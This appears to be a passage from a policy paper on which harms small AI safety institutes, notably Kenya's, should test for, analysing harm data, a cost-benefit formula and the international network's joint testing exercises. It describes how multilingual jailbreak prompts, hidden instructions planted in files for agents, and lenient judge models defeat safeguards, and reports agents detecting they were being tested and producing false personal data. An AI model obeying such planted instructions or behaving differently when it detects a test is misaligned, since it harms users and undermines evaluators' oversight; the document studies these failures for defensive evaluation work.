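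Testers cannot easily get a representative sample either. Much local misinformation travels through private, encrypted groups, and researchers see only what members forward to them. They do not know how many messages circulated or what share was false, so they cannot work out how many of a detector's alarms would be right. The false-alarm calculation above required knowing that share, which was 1 per cent of the clips.

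People who know the area will also disagree with each other. If local fact-checkers give different verdicts on a fifth of the claims in a test set, a three-point difference between two chatbots doesn't show which is better. Sarcasm, nicknames for politicians and insults that only one community understands make agreement less likely, and a judge model that knows the language poorly would be worse at judging them than the fact-checkers.

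A government institute that rules on what is false will sooner or later have to rule on a claim about the government. Officials can abuse a fairness metric too, but an outsider with the data can redo the calculation, which is impossible with a secret judgement that a report of police shootings was "misleading". An institute that wants to work on misinformation should publish its test items and let people outside government choose many of them.

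It is safest to begin with questions that have an official, undisputed answer, as in the Kenyan election chatbot example. Questions about vaccination schedules or the documents a farmer needs for a subsidy would also work. Such a test would miss the riot video, but an institute could run it in ten languages and repeat it whenever the chatbot changed.

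## Where a small institute's effort does most good

People who would test for fraud first and people who would test for cyberattacks first could agree on every method described so far, but they would still disagree about which test an institute with a dozen staff should run next. The first group would probably point to fraud victims, and the second to a disaster so large that even a small chance of it outweighs the harm to those victims. Both arguments depend on the size of the harm, and data on present harms are surprisingly limited.

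### Counting present harms

Many of the available figures are in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The UN General Assembly set up this panel of 40 experts in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI without prescribing policy.

The panel reports that an estimated 1.2 million children have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes in 11 countries of the global South, which have fewer than a billion people between them. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child abuse material online, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. Because the second figure counts files that analysts examined rather than children affected, a government that had only that figure could easily think the problem was a hundred times smaller.

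Counts of election deepfakes are less informative. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, and 30 of those countries held elections in that period or planned them for 2024. That is about two per country, so the researchers probably missed many. The count also doesn't show whether any deepfake changed a vote. The panel's clearest election cases also come from rich countries. In the United States, robocalls in a cloned voice of the president urged people not to vote in a primary. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election, but the dispute is partly about whether a platform showed one candidate's material more often than a rival's, which a deepfake test would not detect.

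Fraud should be easier to measure because victims lose countable sums of money. The panel lists fraud among the malicious uses of AI but gives no figure for losses, and its example of an AI scam on East African mobile money platforms is hypothetical. Police totals would not provide one, because victims of phone scams often can't tell whether software cloned a relative's voice or a person imitated it. The police total for all phone fraud is an upper limit on reported losses from voice cloning, which could be a small part of it.

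Companies that sell detectors may offer more exact figures, but they profit when buyers are frightened, and they choose what to count. They can count blocked attempts, which outnumber successful thefts, or describe a rise from two cases to 32 as growth of 1,500 per cent. Careful bodies can also state a figure too loosely. The UN panel says in one passage that 99 per cent of deepfake videos target women and girls, but in another only that women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography. The narrower claim is easier to believe, since many political deepfakes show men.

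Audits of deployed systems are more useful to someone who has to make a decision. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" as "diabetes". These examples show that dangerous errors happen, but the panel doesn't give the error rate a clinic would need to compare the software with a human interpreter. The panel's example of an AI health assistant in a national health app is more useful to a buyer. The assistant sorted patients correctly at first contact 93 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a similar foreign product, which therefore made about twice as many mistakes.

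### Who bears the risk

The UN panel found that AI risks fall more heavily on the global South, which it attributed to reliance on foreign software, limited capacity to withstand and repair damage, and data gaps that make systems work less well locally. Orembo cites the panel in her argument for African testing, and the third cause clearly supports her. The other two apply at least as well to a cyberattack. The finding appears in the panel's chapter on security, next to warnings about critical infrastructure, so anyone who puts catastrophic risks first can cite it too.

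The panel also acknowledges that most evidence about AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Its finding about the global South is therefore based more on reasoning about weak institutions than on measured losses. That reasoning is sensible, but a government can't use it to work out how much more of the risk its citizens bear, or which harms that risk comes from.

The panel could not draw a confident conclusion about biological risk, so a government that wants a yearly probability for an AI-assisted pandemic will still have to guess. The panel reports that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered organisms, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it would not have examined state weapons programmes.

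The panel found that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, which connects the two kinds of harm. A safeguard that blocks a request for malicious code in English might let it through in Tigrinya, and an institute with Tigrinya speakers is well placed to test for this.

### From the size of a harm to the value of a test

Suppose the figures were perfect and everyone agreed that one harm was twice as large as another. An institute still couldn't conclude that it should test for the larger one, because a test helps only if someone acts on the result and would not have had it otherwise. A rough formula is:

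*gain from a test = expected yearly loss × share of that loss that acting could prevent × chance that the result changes a decision × chance that nobody else supplies the result*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI fraud costs a country $100 million a year. A test could show which banks' phone checks can be fooled by a cloned voice, and fixing the weakness could prevent 10 per cent of the losses. There is a 30 per cent chance that the banks would fix it because of the test, and a 90 per cent chance that nobody else would run the test. The expected gain from running it is $2.7 million a year.

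The same country faces a 0.1 per cent chance each year of an AI-assisted catastrophe that would cost $50 billion, so its expected yearly loss is $50 million. Acting on a test could prevent 5 per cent of that loss. But the country doesn't control the model, so there is only a 2 per cent chance that its result would change a decision. Larger institutes are also testing already, so there is only a 10 per cent chance that nobody else would supply the result. The expected gain is therefore $5,000, which is less than the test would cost.

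| Invented case | Expected yearly loss | Share preventable | Chance of changing a decision | Chance nobody else supplies it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $100m | 10% | 30% | 90% | $2.7m |
| Catastrophe, 0.1% a year | $50m | 5% | 2% | 10% | $5,000 |
| Catastrophe, 0.1% a year, with a result that officials need and nobody else has | $50m | 5% | 30% | 100% | $0.75m |
| Catastrophe, 1% a year, with such a result | $500m | 5% | 30% | 100% | $7.5m |

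In the first two rows, the fraud test is worth 540 times as much as the catastrophe test. Expected loss accounts for a factor of two, and the preventable share for another two. The remaining factor of 135 comes from the last two inputs, which don't depend on how bad the harm is.

For the two tests to be worth the same, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would have to reach 54 per cent on the second row's assumptions, but only 0.36 per cent on the third row's. Arguments over whether a catastrophe is likely may therefore make no difference to a particular institute until people have settled whether anyone would use its result.

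An institute might estimate the last two chances to within a factor of three or so by asking others what they are testing and interviewing the officials who would use a result. But its estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If that chance lies anywhere between 0.001 and 1 per cent, the catastrophe test is worth between $50 and $50,000 on the second row's assumptions, which is always less than the fraud test. On the third row's assumptions, it is worth between $7,500 and $7.5 million, so the formula can't rank the two tests.

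The third row could apply to a real case in which an electricity company plans to let an AI agent run part of the grid and promises to wait for the institute's result, and no foreign institute would test that system. But the grid agent is only one of many ways a catastrophe could happen. If it accounts for 1 per cent of the expected loss, the gain falls from $750,000 to $7,500. The fraud figure shrinks in the same way if the test covers one bank instead of the whole country, so an institute has to count only the losses its test covers.

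The formula also leaves out the cost of the test. If the fraud test costs $300,000 and the catastrophe test, which needs a laboratory, costs $2.5 million, the fraud test returns $9 per dollar. The catastrophe test returns only $3 per dollar even in the last row, where its total gain is larger than the fraud test's.

Dollars are also a poor measure of some harms. Losing fifty dollars may wipe out a market trader's stock for the week, while a bank wouldn't notice the loss. A sexualised deepfake of a schoolgirl may harm her without costing anyone money. An institute could count people seriously harmed instead, but it would then have to compare the harm to the girl with a death in an epidemic. That comparison is a value judgement, which is one reason the argument from self-determination still matters after the institute has done the arithmetic.

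### Finding a result that someone will use

The AI Security Institute summarises a procedure from France's institute, INESIA, that starts with the decision a test will inform. Starting there helps to estimate the third input, the chance that the result changes a decision. For the fraud test, the institute running it could ask the banks to write down in advance how often a cloned voice would have to get through before they changed their phone checks. If no bank will name a number, that chance is probably well below 30 per cent.

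Before a test, officials can easily promise to act on the result. After a few years, the institute's own records would be a better guide to whether they will. If only one of its last ten results changed anything, it should start by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the next one will, however keen the officials sound.

A changed decision prevents harm only if someone can carry it out. In a medical example from the UN panel, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease and saved thousands from blindness, because a care network already existed to treat them. Screening in a district without eye doctors would have produced the same diagnoses but far less benefit. Similarly, a deepfake test would do little good for an electoral commission that has no way to reach voters.

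INESIA's second step, a light test before a deeper one, can save a small institute a lot of money. Suppose five ministries each have a chatbot, and a full test costs $300,000 while a light one costs $20,000. Full tests of all five would cost $1.5 million. Light tests would cost $100,000, and if one found a problem, a full test of that chatbot would bring the total to $400,000.

These savings depend on the light test detecting the problem. The institute would learn almost nothing about a chatbot's failures in Tigrinya by asking it a hundred questions in English. In biology, a light test can instead overstate the risk, because a model may do very well on a written test and still give a novice little help in the laboratory, as the Boston trial suggested. INESIA also wants evaluators to state a test's limits clearly in their reports, which is especially important for light tests because officials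 may read "no signal found" as "safe".

The French advice tends to favour present harms, because somebody is usually already responsible for them. A central bank regulates lenders and an electoral commission informs voters, but many governments have no official whose job includes loss of control of AI. An institute that tested only to inform decisions that officials already make would do no work on that risk, and the government might never appoint an official for it because it had never received any evidence about it. The institute could reduce this problem by spending a few days a year reading foreign test results and briefing ministers.

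### Are frontier results really shared?

The low value of the catastrophe test also depends on larger institutes sharing their results. In principle, sharing takes them almost no effort. If Britain tests a model and Kenya uses the result, Nigeria can use it just as well. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. A test result meets only the first condition, because an institute can choose not to publish it. If the institute shares it only with a few trusted partners, the result is closer to what economists call a club good.

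The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post in the network's series on good practice, recommends openness by default. Evaluators should explain what a test is for, how they ran it, which version of the model they used and how uncertain the result is, and should disclose conflicts of interest. The advice on uncertainty would help a ministry that compares products. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 89 per cent, so a second model that scores 87 isn't necessarily better.

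The Canadian institute then advises evaluators not to publish questions and answers that explain how to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, methods that got past a model's safeguards, or a large part of any test set that developers might use for training. For dangerous material, evaluators can describe how they built and checked the questions, perhaps with artificial examples. It says they can share more sensitive details with the developer or with trusted bodies, such as members of the international network.

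Under this advice, a Nigerian ministry could learn that a model is good at cyberattacks and how sure the testers are of this, which is enough to justify installing security updates faster. The ministry would not receive the prompts that defeated the safeguards, so it couldn't check whether they also work on its own chatbot or in Hausa. Kenya might receive them as a member of the network. So for some results, the chance that nobody else will supply them may be 10 per cent for Kenya and close to 100 per cent for Nigeria.

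The Canadian post describes what evaluators should do but doesn't record what they have shared. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) recommends that the two largest institutes share some kinds of information with the network and withhold others, so even members should not expect to receive everything. According to the UN panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to give them, which limits what an institute has to share in the first place.

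The United States may also have become less open. Miller (2026) reports in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the American institute to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models. This claim comes from one article on a small investment news site and needs confirmation. If it is right, countries that rely on published American results will have to find other sources.

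Even if every large institute stopped sharing, that alone would not make the catastrophe test in the invented example worthwhile. The last input in the second row would rise from 10 to 100 per cent, and the gain from $5,000 to $50,000, but the country would still have only a 2 per cent chance of changing anything with the result. Secrecy matters much more for tests that officials are ready to act on, such as a test used to decide whether a power company may use a particular model.

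There is also a good argument for repeating a test that someone else has shared. If any single test has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability, two independent tests would both miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But a small institute that borrows the British tasks, software and judge model would probably make the same mistakes, so its test would add little. It would do better to write a few new tasks, or to repeat the test in a language the first team did not use.

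Results about present harms can be shared too, which weakens the claim that nobody else will supply them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute works on impersonation and fraud, among other risks. If Canadian tests of cloned voices gave Kenyan banks half of what they needed, the last input for fraud would fall from 90 to 45 per cent and the gain from $2.7 million to $1.35 million. The remaining gain would still be large, and would come mostly from testing what Canada would not, such as Swahili speech and mobile money.

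Neighbouring countries could share those parts as well. Swahili is spoken across East Africa, so one good test of Swahili voice cloning could serve several governments. But each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. Orembo thinks few of Africa's 54 countries could build a sophisticated institute alone, and proposes a regional one under the African Union to pool scarce experts. This would remove the reason to wait if members paid a fixed contribution. It would help less with testing one country's welfare system, which its neighbours have little reason to fund.

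### Does talk of catastrophe take money from present harms?

The calculation depends on officials comparing tests calmly. Some critics doubt that they will, fearing that dramatic stories about human extinction draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this complaint from the standpoint of the global South. It accepts that existential risks deserve some attention, but objects to treating them as the most important risks while misinformation is already doing harm in countries such as Kenya.

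*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say, for example, that such talk increases hype and investment. But the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk, and even if the talk caused some of the investment, more investment would not necessarily mean less work on bias or fraud. The paper does accept that technology executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves could be a distraction.

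Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the complaint. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms. Participants were also much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones.

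This is good evidence that worrying more about one risk doesn't make people worry less about another. It also suggests that a politician who funds tests for fraud would not be ignoring public opinion. But the experiments measured what people said after reading headlines. Testing budgets depend on ministers, donors and institute directors, who may hear the same warnings for years from people with money to offer.

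*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Their claim is about institutions, so it could be true even though the survey participants were not distracted.

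Money and staff time are also limited in a way that worry isn't, so more work on one risk can mean less on another. An institute might have twelve staff, four of whom test for fraud, when the minister asks for more work on cyberattacks after the cyber incidents of 2026. She could pay for two new people and keep the fraud team at four, or move two people from that team and halve fraud testing, though she may be just as worried about fraud as before. Her answers to an opinion survey would be the same in both cases, so finding out whether talk of catastrophe has displaced other work requires the institute's staffing records.

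## What the network's joint exercises tested, and who decided

In the three joint testing exercises the international network has published, members mostly tested whether models would help with crime, give away private information or break into computers. None of the exercises tested for biological weapons or loss of control, or for deepfakes, bias or local misinformation. The members were more interested in learning how to run such tests than in ranking the models. Kenya, the only developing country in the network, wrote ten fraud tasks for the latest exercise. Singapore and Britain ran most of the tests and set most of the rules.

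### A pilot on general knowledge

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, when the network first met. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, on three benchmarks. According to the American fact sheet that announced the network, the benchmarks covered general academic knowledge, multilingual ability and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model makes up information that isn't in the text it was given.

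The American institute tested the model on exam questions in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The pilot's report names only the three leaders and mentions unspecified "input" from other members, so there is no record of Kenya helping with that comparison. The network therefore included Swahili in its testing before any documented Kenyan work for it.

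### Five kinds of harm in ten languages

In February 2025, Singapore and Japan led an exercise to test whether models' safeguards still work in languages other than English. Singapore tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili ("Kiswahili" in the network's reports). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists five categories of harm.

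| Category | Prompts | What the model should not do |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | Fall for tricks that override its instructions or extract a password |
| Privacy | 148 | Help to disclose private or sensitive information |
| Intellectual property | 100 | Help with plagiarism and similar violations |
| Violent crime | 100 | Encourage or enable crimes such as murder |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | Enable crimes such as money laundering or tax evasion |

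All the prompts came from existing benchmarks, two of them American and one Japanese. Fraud presumably belonged under non-violent crime, although Vij and colleagues do not include it among their examples.

On average, human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Both models were usually a little safer in English than in other languages. Privacy was an exception, because in English the models often gave a warning but still supplied the information. Safeguards against jailbreaking were weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time.

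The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili, depending on the category. Vij and colleagues kept the results anonymous, so a Kenyan ministry choosing between the models could not tell from them which was safer. Kenyan staff reviewed the Swahili answers and noticed that a model sometimes repeated the question, replied in English or answered a different question. In some cases a model refused outright in English but partly complied in Swahili before refusing.

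Translation alone did not make the prompts suit each country. Telugu speakers had to assess a question about a man in Yokohama, and one model answered it with a confused passage about the American actress Reese Witherspoon. Canada's Cantonese-language reviewers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt about misusing the poem no longer tested for a copyright violation there. A Kenyan test of financial crime would have the same problem if it borrowed questions that assumed another country's tax law.

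The exercise also compared human reviewers with a judge model. They disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15 per cent). Swahili was not among the six. Answers that opened with a caution often misled the judge. For example, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the details would help the user run the test.

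Britain led a separate set of cyber tests on Mistral Large, using 40 capture-the-flag tasks from a public benchmark called Cybench and a larger set of questions written by France. Japan and South Korea translated material so that members could compare languages. Unlike in the pilot, members agreed on prompts and software for the cyber tests in advance, which made the results quicker to review. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warned against treating the results of either part as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

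### Agents with simulated bank accounts and inboxes

The July 2025 exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which can use tools as well as write answers. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and Britain again led the cyber tests. The American institute did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fraud and leak tests worked.

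Each agent received a task and a choice of simulated tools, such as an email program. It planned its next step, used a tool if it needed one, looked at the result and continued until it gave a final answer. The testers recorded the whole sequence, since an agent can send someone's bank details to a stranger and then write a harmless closing message. Each language had 156 tasks, which covered three situations:

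- **A harmful request.** The user might ask the agent to find a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused.
- **A harmless request with a trap.** The user might ask the agent to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The agent had to avoid carrying out the hidden instruction without refusing the user's own request.
- **A harmless request that needed care.** The user might ask the agent to post some tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. The agent had to leave the password out or ask what to do.

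The larger agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23 per cent. Their highest pass rates in any single language were 57 and 35 per cent. The chatbots in the February exercise had done much better, though the models and tasks were different.

The smaller agent's 77 per cent failure rate counts refusals of harmless requests and failures to work the tools, as well as harm. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. South Korea's team recommended reporting refusals of harmful requests separately, which would be more useful to a bank deciding whether to let an agent handle payments.

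An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. Canada's reviewers found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, and suspected that the agents were worse at following Farsi. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language. The same could happen in other languages with little training data, so a reassuring result in one of them may not hold for the next version of a model.

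Two judge models scored the same records as the human reviewers. One model's scores differed from the reviewers' in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23 to 41 per cent. The differences were largest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili in most categories. The judge models were usually too lenient. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both models classified the request as harmless.

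### Kenya's ten fraud tasks

The exercise's dataset list contains 79 fraud tasks. Sixty-nine came from five public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote the other ten and the simulated tools for them. The Swahili appendix gives a count of only 77 fraud tasks, which fits the total of 156, so the testers probably dropped two before the final run.

Seah and colleagues' list describes the Kenyan tasks only as "related to fraud, including phishing, impersonation". That is too brief to show whether the tasks involved mobile money or anything else particular to Kenya, although Adan and colleagues write that they brought regional risks into the exercise. The Kenyan tasks were at least new, whereas the public benchmarks might have been in a model's training data. In one of the other fraud tasks, the agent was told to invent a person and apply for an American Social Security number, a crime that few Kenyan officials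 are likely to come across.

Kenyan staff also translated the material into Swahili and assessed the results. The table shows the share of Swahili tasks that each agent passed.

| Swahili tasks | Larger agent | Smaller agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 49% | 16% |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 52% | 24% |
| All tasks | 51% | 20% |

The larger agent did slightly better in Swahili than it did on average across all nine languages. The agents differed most clearly on the 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, where the larger one passed every time and the smaller one never did. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck, though 13 tasks are too few to estimate it precisely.

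The Kenyan reviewers thought the smaller agent was especially likely to help with impersonation and phishing. It also matched the language of the task only 74 per cent of the time, often switching to English partway through. The larger agent always kept to Swahili but mishandled health data. When a user asked for patient records for "research purposes", it handed them over without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed. The reviewers wanted models to follow regional privacy norms, and recommended investing in human reviewers who are fluent in Swahili.

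Their figures support that recommendation. One judge model disagreed with the human reviewers in 38 per cent of Swahili cases and the other in 42 per cent, slightly more than the maximum disagreement rate in the main report. If the human reviewers were right, an institute that relied on one of these judges alone would misclassify roughly 60 of the 156 tasks.

The Swahili appendix does not report separate results for Kenya's ten tasks, so readers cannot tell whether the agents handled Kenyan scams worse than the fraud in the public benchmarks. Publishing those ten results would have answered that question, which matters to Kenya's banks. It would also have shown whether tasks written in Nairobi reveal anything that imported tasks miss, which is the practical reason for asking more countries to write their own.

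### Cyber tests that mostly tested the method

In the cyber part, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models as agents on Cybench and a second set of 79 tasks. The agents tried each task ten times while the testers varied settings such as the wording of the instructions or the tools available. Most changes made little difference. When the testers doubled the amount of text an agent could process per attempt, the agents solved almost no additional tasks, because those that reached the limit had usually been repeating themselves.

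Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task referred to a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was called encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults in the test environment may have affected 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. An institute that reported only the success rate could therefore make a model look less dangerous than it was. This lesson is still useful, but the success rates are out of date because the British institute has since seen Mythos Preview take over a whole simulated network.

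Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the records of these attempts. The American institute did not take part, but it influenced the tests because the others used its version of Cybench.

### Why the members chose these harms

Seah and colleagues write that the members chose fraud and data leaks after considering the literature on agent safety and common real-world risks. For fraud, they cite a Google report on criminals using AI to write phishing emails and a Forbes column on how agents could help fraudsters. For data leaks, they cite a Boston Consulting Group article on using agents in customer service and as personal assistants. They mention no request from Kenya or any other developing country.

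They do not explain why biology was missing. Biology would be a poor fit for this kind of exercise, because members translate tasks, pass results between institutes and publish much of what they learn. Doing that with instructions for growing a virus would be risky. The British and American institutes can test for such risks themselves, so the network's choices don't show that they consider pathogens less important than fraud.

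Loss of control came up only by accident, when some agents detected that they were in a simulation. The reviewers counted at least two such cases in English for the larger agent and five for the smaller one. One of these agents produced false personal data while advising the user to be ethical about such exercises. A model that detects a test may behave differently outside it, which would undermine tests for loss of control, but the exercise was not designed to measure this.

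The network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise. Adan and colleagues looked for one and had found none by October 2026. The closest equivalent is a joint test by two members, Singapore and South Korea, which Baek, Noh and colleagues describe in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (June 2026). The July exercise had shown that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to steal it, so the two institutes tested three agents, without an attacker, on 12 routine tasks such as processing a refund or preparing for a new employee's arrival.

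Baek and colleagues also avoided mistaking incompetent agents for safe ones. They wrote five to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task and scored correctness and safety separately. If an email was not supposed to reveal someone's health information, and the agent never sent it, they marked that criterion as not applicable and counted how often this happened. None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Agents often finished the task but looked up information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people.

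A hospital or tax office in Nairobi could use these methods, but the scenarios are mostly about office work and customer service. The 2026 test continued the work on data leaks but left out fraud, the subject Kenya had contributed tasks on.

The network's plans also focus on method. Its first guidance on good practice, completed in July 2026, covers how to design, run and compare tests, and builds on the American document NIST AI 800-2. The AI Security Institute's summary of the guidance does not specify which harms should come first. The members intend to write more guidance, focusing particularly on what agents can do. That could improve tests for either fraud or cyberattacks, depending on who writes the tasks.

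### Who ran the models

For each of the three exercises, Adan and colleagues recorded whether each member institute led any part, contributed to the design or ran models itself. This gave them 29 records, because the American institute missed the last exercise. The table gives the totals.

| Institute | Ran models (out of exercises with a documented role) | Led or added to the design | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
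| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 | none |
| France | 1 of 2 | 2 | none |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 | none |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | none | none |
| Kenya | none of 2 | 1 | none |
| Canada | none of 2 | none | none |

Institutes ran models in all eight documented roles where they led an exercise, but in only five of the 14 other documented roles. Kenya reviewed Swahili answers in February 2025 and wrote fraud tasks in July, but the reports never mention it running a model. It was one of four institutes that helped design the July exercise without leading any part of it, and the other three (Australia, France and South Korea) all ran models.

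This paper introduces the distinction between framework, content and infrastructure authority, and Kenya's fraud tasks show how the three can be separated. Kenya had content authority because it wrote the tasks. Singapore had most of the framework authority because it wrote the reviewers' instructions and led the analysis. It also had infrastructure authority because it ran the tasks on Moonshot, its own testing software.

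A team with framework authority can change a test's result without changing the task. Suppose an agent agrees to write a message that poses as a mobile money company, but then stops to ask for the victim's phone number. Under the exercise's rules, the agent would fail because it had begun to carry out a harmful request. Some judge models passed agents in similar cases because the agents had not finished the job. A Kenyan team with framework authority might instead score whether the agent produced a message that would fool a Kenyan customer, which the existing scores do not measure.

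Control over the testing infrastructure determines whether a team can test again. If the developer released a new version of the smaller agent, Singapore could rerun the ten tasks the same week. Kenya might have to ask Singapore to rerun them, or find its own computing power and software staff.

### How much of this is dependence?

The table does not clearly show that rich members run the tests while the poor one supplies the labour. Canada, like Kenya, has no record of running a model, though it translated prompts, reviewed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, and helped to analyse the cyber tests. Kenya's documented contribution to the design was larger than Canada's. Japan ran models in February 2025 but has no documented runs in July.

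Adan and colleagues acknowledge that documents cannot show whether an institute chose its role. Kenya's staff may have preferred to write fraud tasks while Singapore looked after the servers, which would be a sensible use of a small team. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so some roles may have gone unrecorded. For the pilot, the roles of seven of the ten members are unknown.

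Institutes that did not lead also had some influence on the rules. Members' discussions during the February exercise led to a "not applicable" label for answers that were neither safe nor unsafe. After feedback from that exercise, Singapore kept the judge models' verdicts out of the main review sheets to avoid swaying the human reviewers. In July, France wrote alternative instructions for the judge and ran its own tests with them, although Seah and colleagues left those tests out of the headline results. It is unclear from the reports whether any of the changes to the rules came from Kenya.

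An institute can also influence the network without running models. Canada wrote one of the network's 2026 posts on good practice, and Kenya could propose another on testing for mobile money fraud, which would cost far less than buying servers.

Adan and colleagues also observe that the judge models were least reliable in languages whose speakers had little control over the exercise. That was broadly true in July 2025. In February, however, the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, although Japan helped lead the exercise, and there was little disagreement in Swahili. The choice of judge model and the difficulty of the tasks probably explain more of the errors than who controlled the exercise.

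Kenya could overcome some of its dependence without anyone's permission. The prompts from the February exercise are in Moonshot's public repository, and anyone can download both models. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the exercise, but it doesn't seem to need one to use that material. It would still need computers and staff. The July exercise would be harder to repeat because the larger agent was a closed model, which Kenya could use only on its developer's terms.

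The computers may cost less than expected. Adan and colleagues also examined 12 evaluation projects in Africa, including SAfriSenti, a South African project on recognising opinions in tweets. Its team used university machines and paid cloud services, had no specific funding, and kept control of the design, testing and publication. The number of volunteers available to label tweets limited the project's scale. In another case, a Spanish team analysed ultrasound scans from five African countries on a single ordinary graphics card. The African hospitals supplied the scans but took no part in the analysis, and expensive hardware cannot have been the reason.

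Working outside the network does not guarantee control either. Masakhane, an African research community, designed a benchmark called Uhura in six African languages and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic using free credits from OpenAI. Several of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI. The team could publish what it found, but the companies could have cut off its access. Adan and colleagues judged that no African project achieved more than partial independence if it led its own design but did not control its own computing. This is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

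### What the exercises say about the two hypotheses

The exercises are poor evidence that the network moves members toward testing for catastrophic risks, because cyberattacks were the only one they tested for. Kenyan staff helped analyse the cyber tests, but nobody has published how many hours this took or what they would have done instead.

The exercises also took up Kenyan staff time. Kenya's staff wrote only ten of the 156 tasks, but they had to prepare all of them in Swahili, along with 132 simulated tools, and then assess 312 records, one per task for each agent. If each record took 15 minutes, an invented but plausible figure, the assessment would have taken one person 78 hours, or about two working weeks, not counting the translation. The report credits four Kenyan contributors, so this was probably manageable, and they would have learned how to test agents. But a larger exercise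 every few months could leave a team that small with little time for its own tests.

The evidence that Kenya changed what the network tests is also weak. Fraud and impersonation were on the agenda at the network's first meeting, under the topic of synthetic content. If Kenya had written no fraud tasks, the July exercise would still have had 69, scored under Singapore's rules. The published reasons for choosing fraud might leave out a request Kenya made in a meeting, so minutes could change this judgement.

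The exercises covered two of India's languages, Hindi and Telugu, although India is not a member of the network. The pilot had likewise tested Swahili without any documented Kenyan help. The network can therefore test a country's languages without its government joining. Taking part allowed Kenya to have its own staff judge the Swahili answers and to add its own tasks. The official record shows no Indian institute doing either.

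This is real influence over content, and it grew within five months. It is unknown whether that influence would have extended to the framework, because the network has published no exercise since. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant in a joint exercise should lead the testing of at least one category of harm, including its measures and scoring, and receive direct access to the models. If Kenya led the fraud testing in the next exercise on those terms, and other members ran tests by its rules, that would be much better evidence of influence than ten more tasks.

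## Whether membership changed national priorities

Almost two years after Kenya joined the network, its officials still talk mainly about deepfakes and misinformation. Nothing in their recent speeches suggests that membership has shifted their attention to biological weapons or loss of control over AI. But governments don't always spend money on the harms they talk about. India, which is outside the network, has also put deepfakes and bias first.

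### Kenya since November 2024

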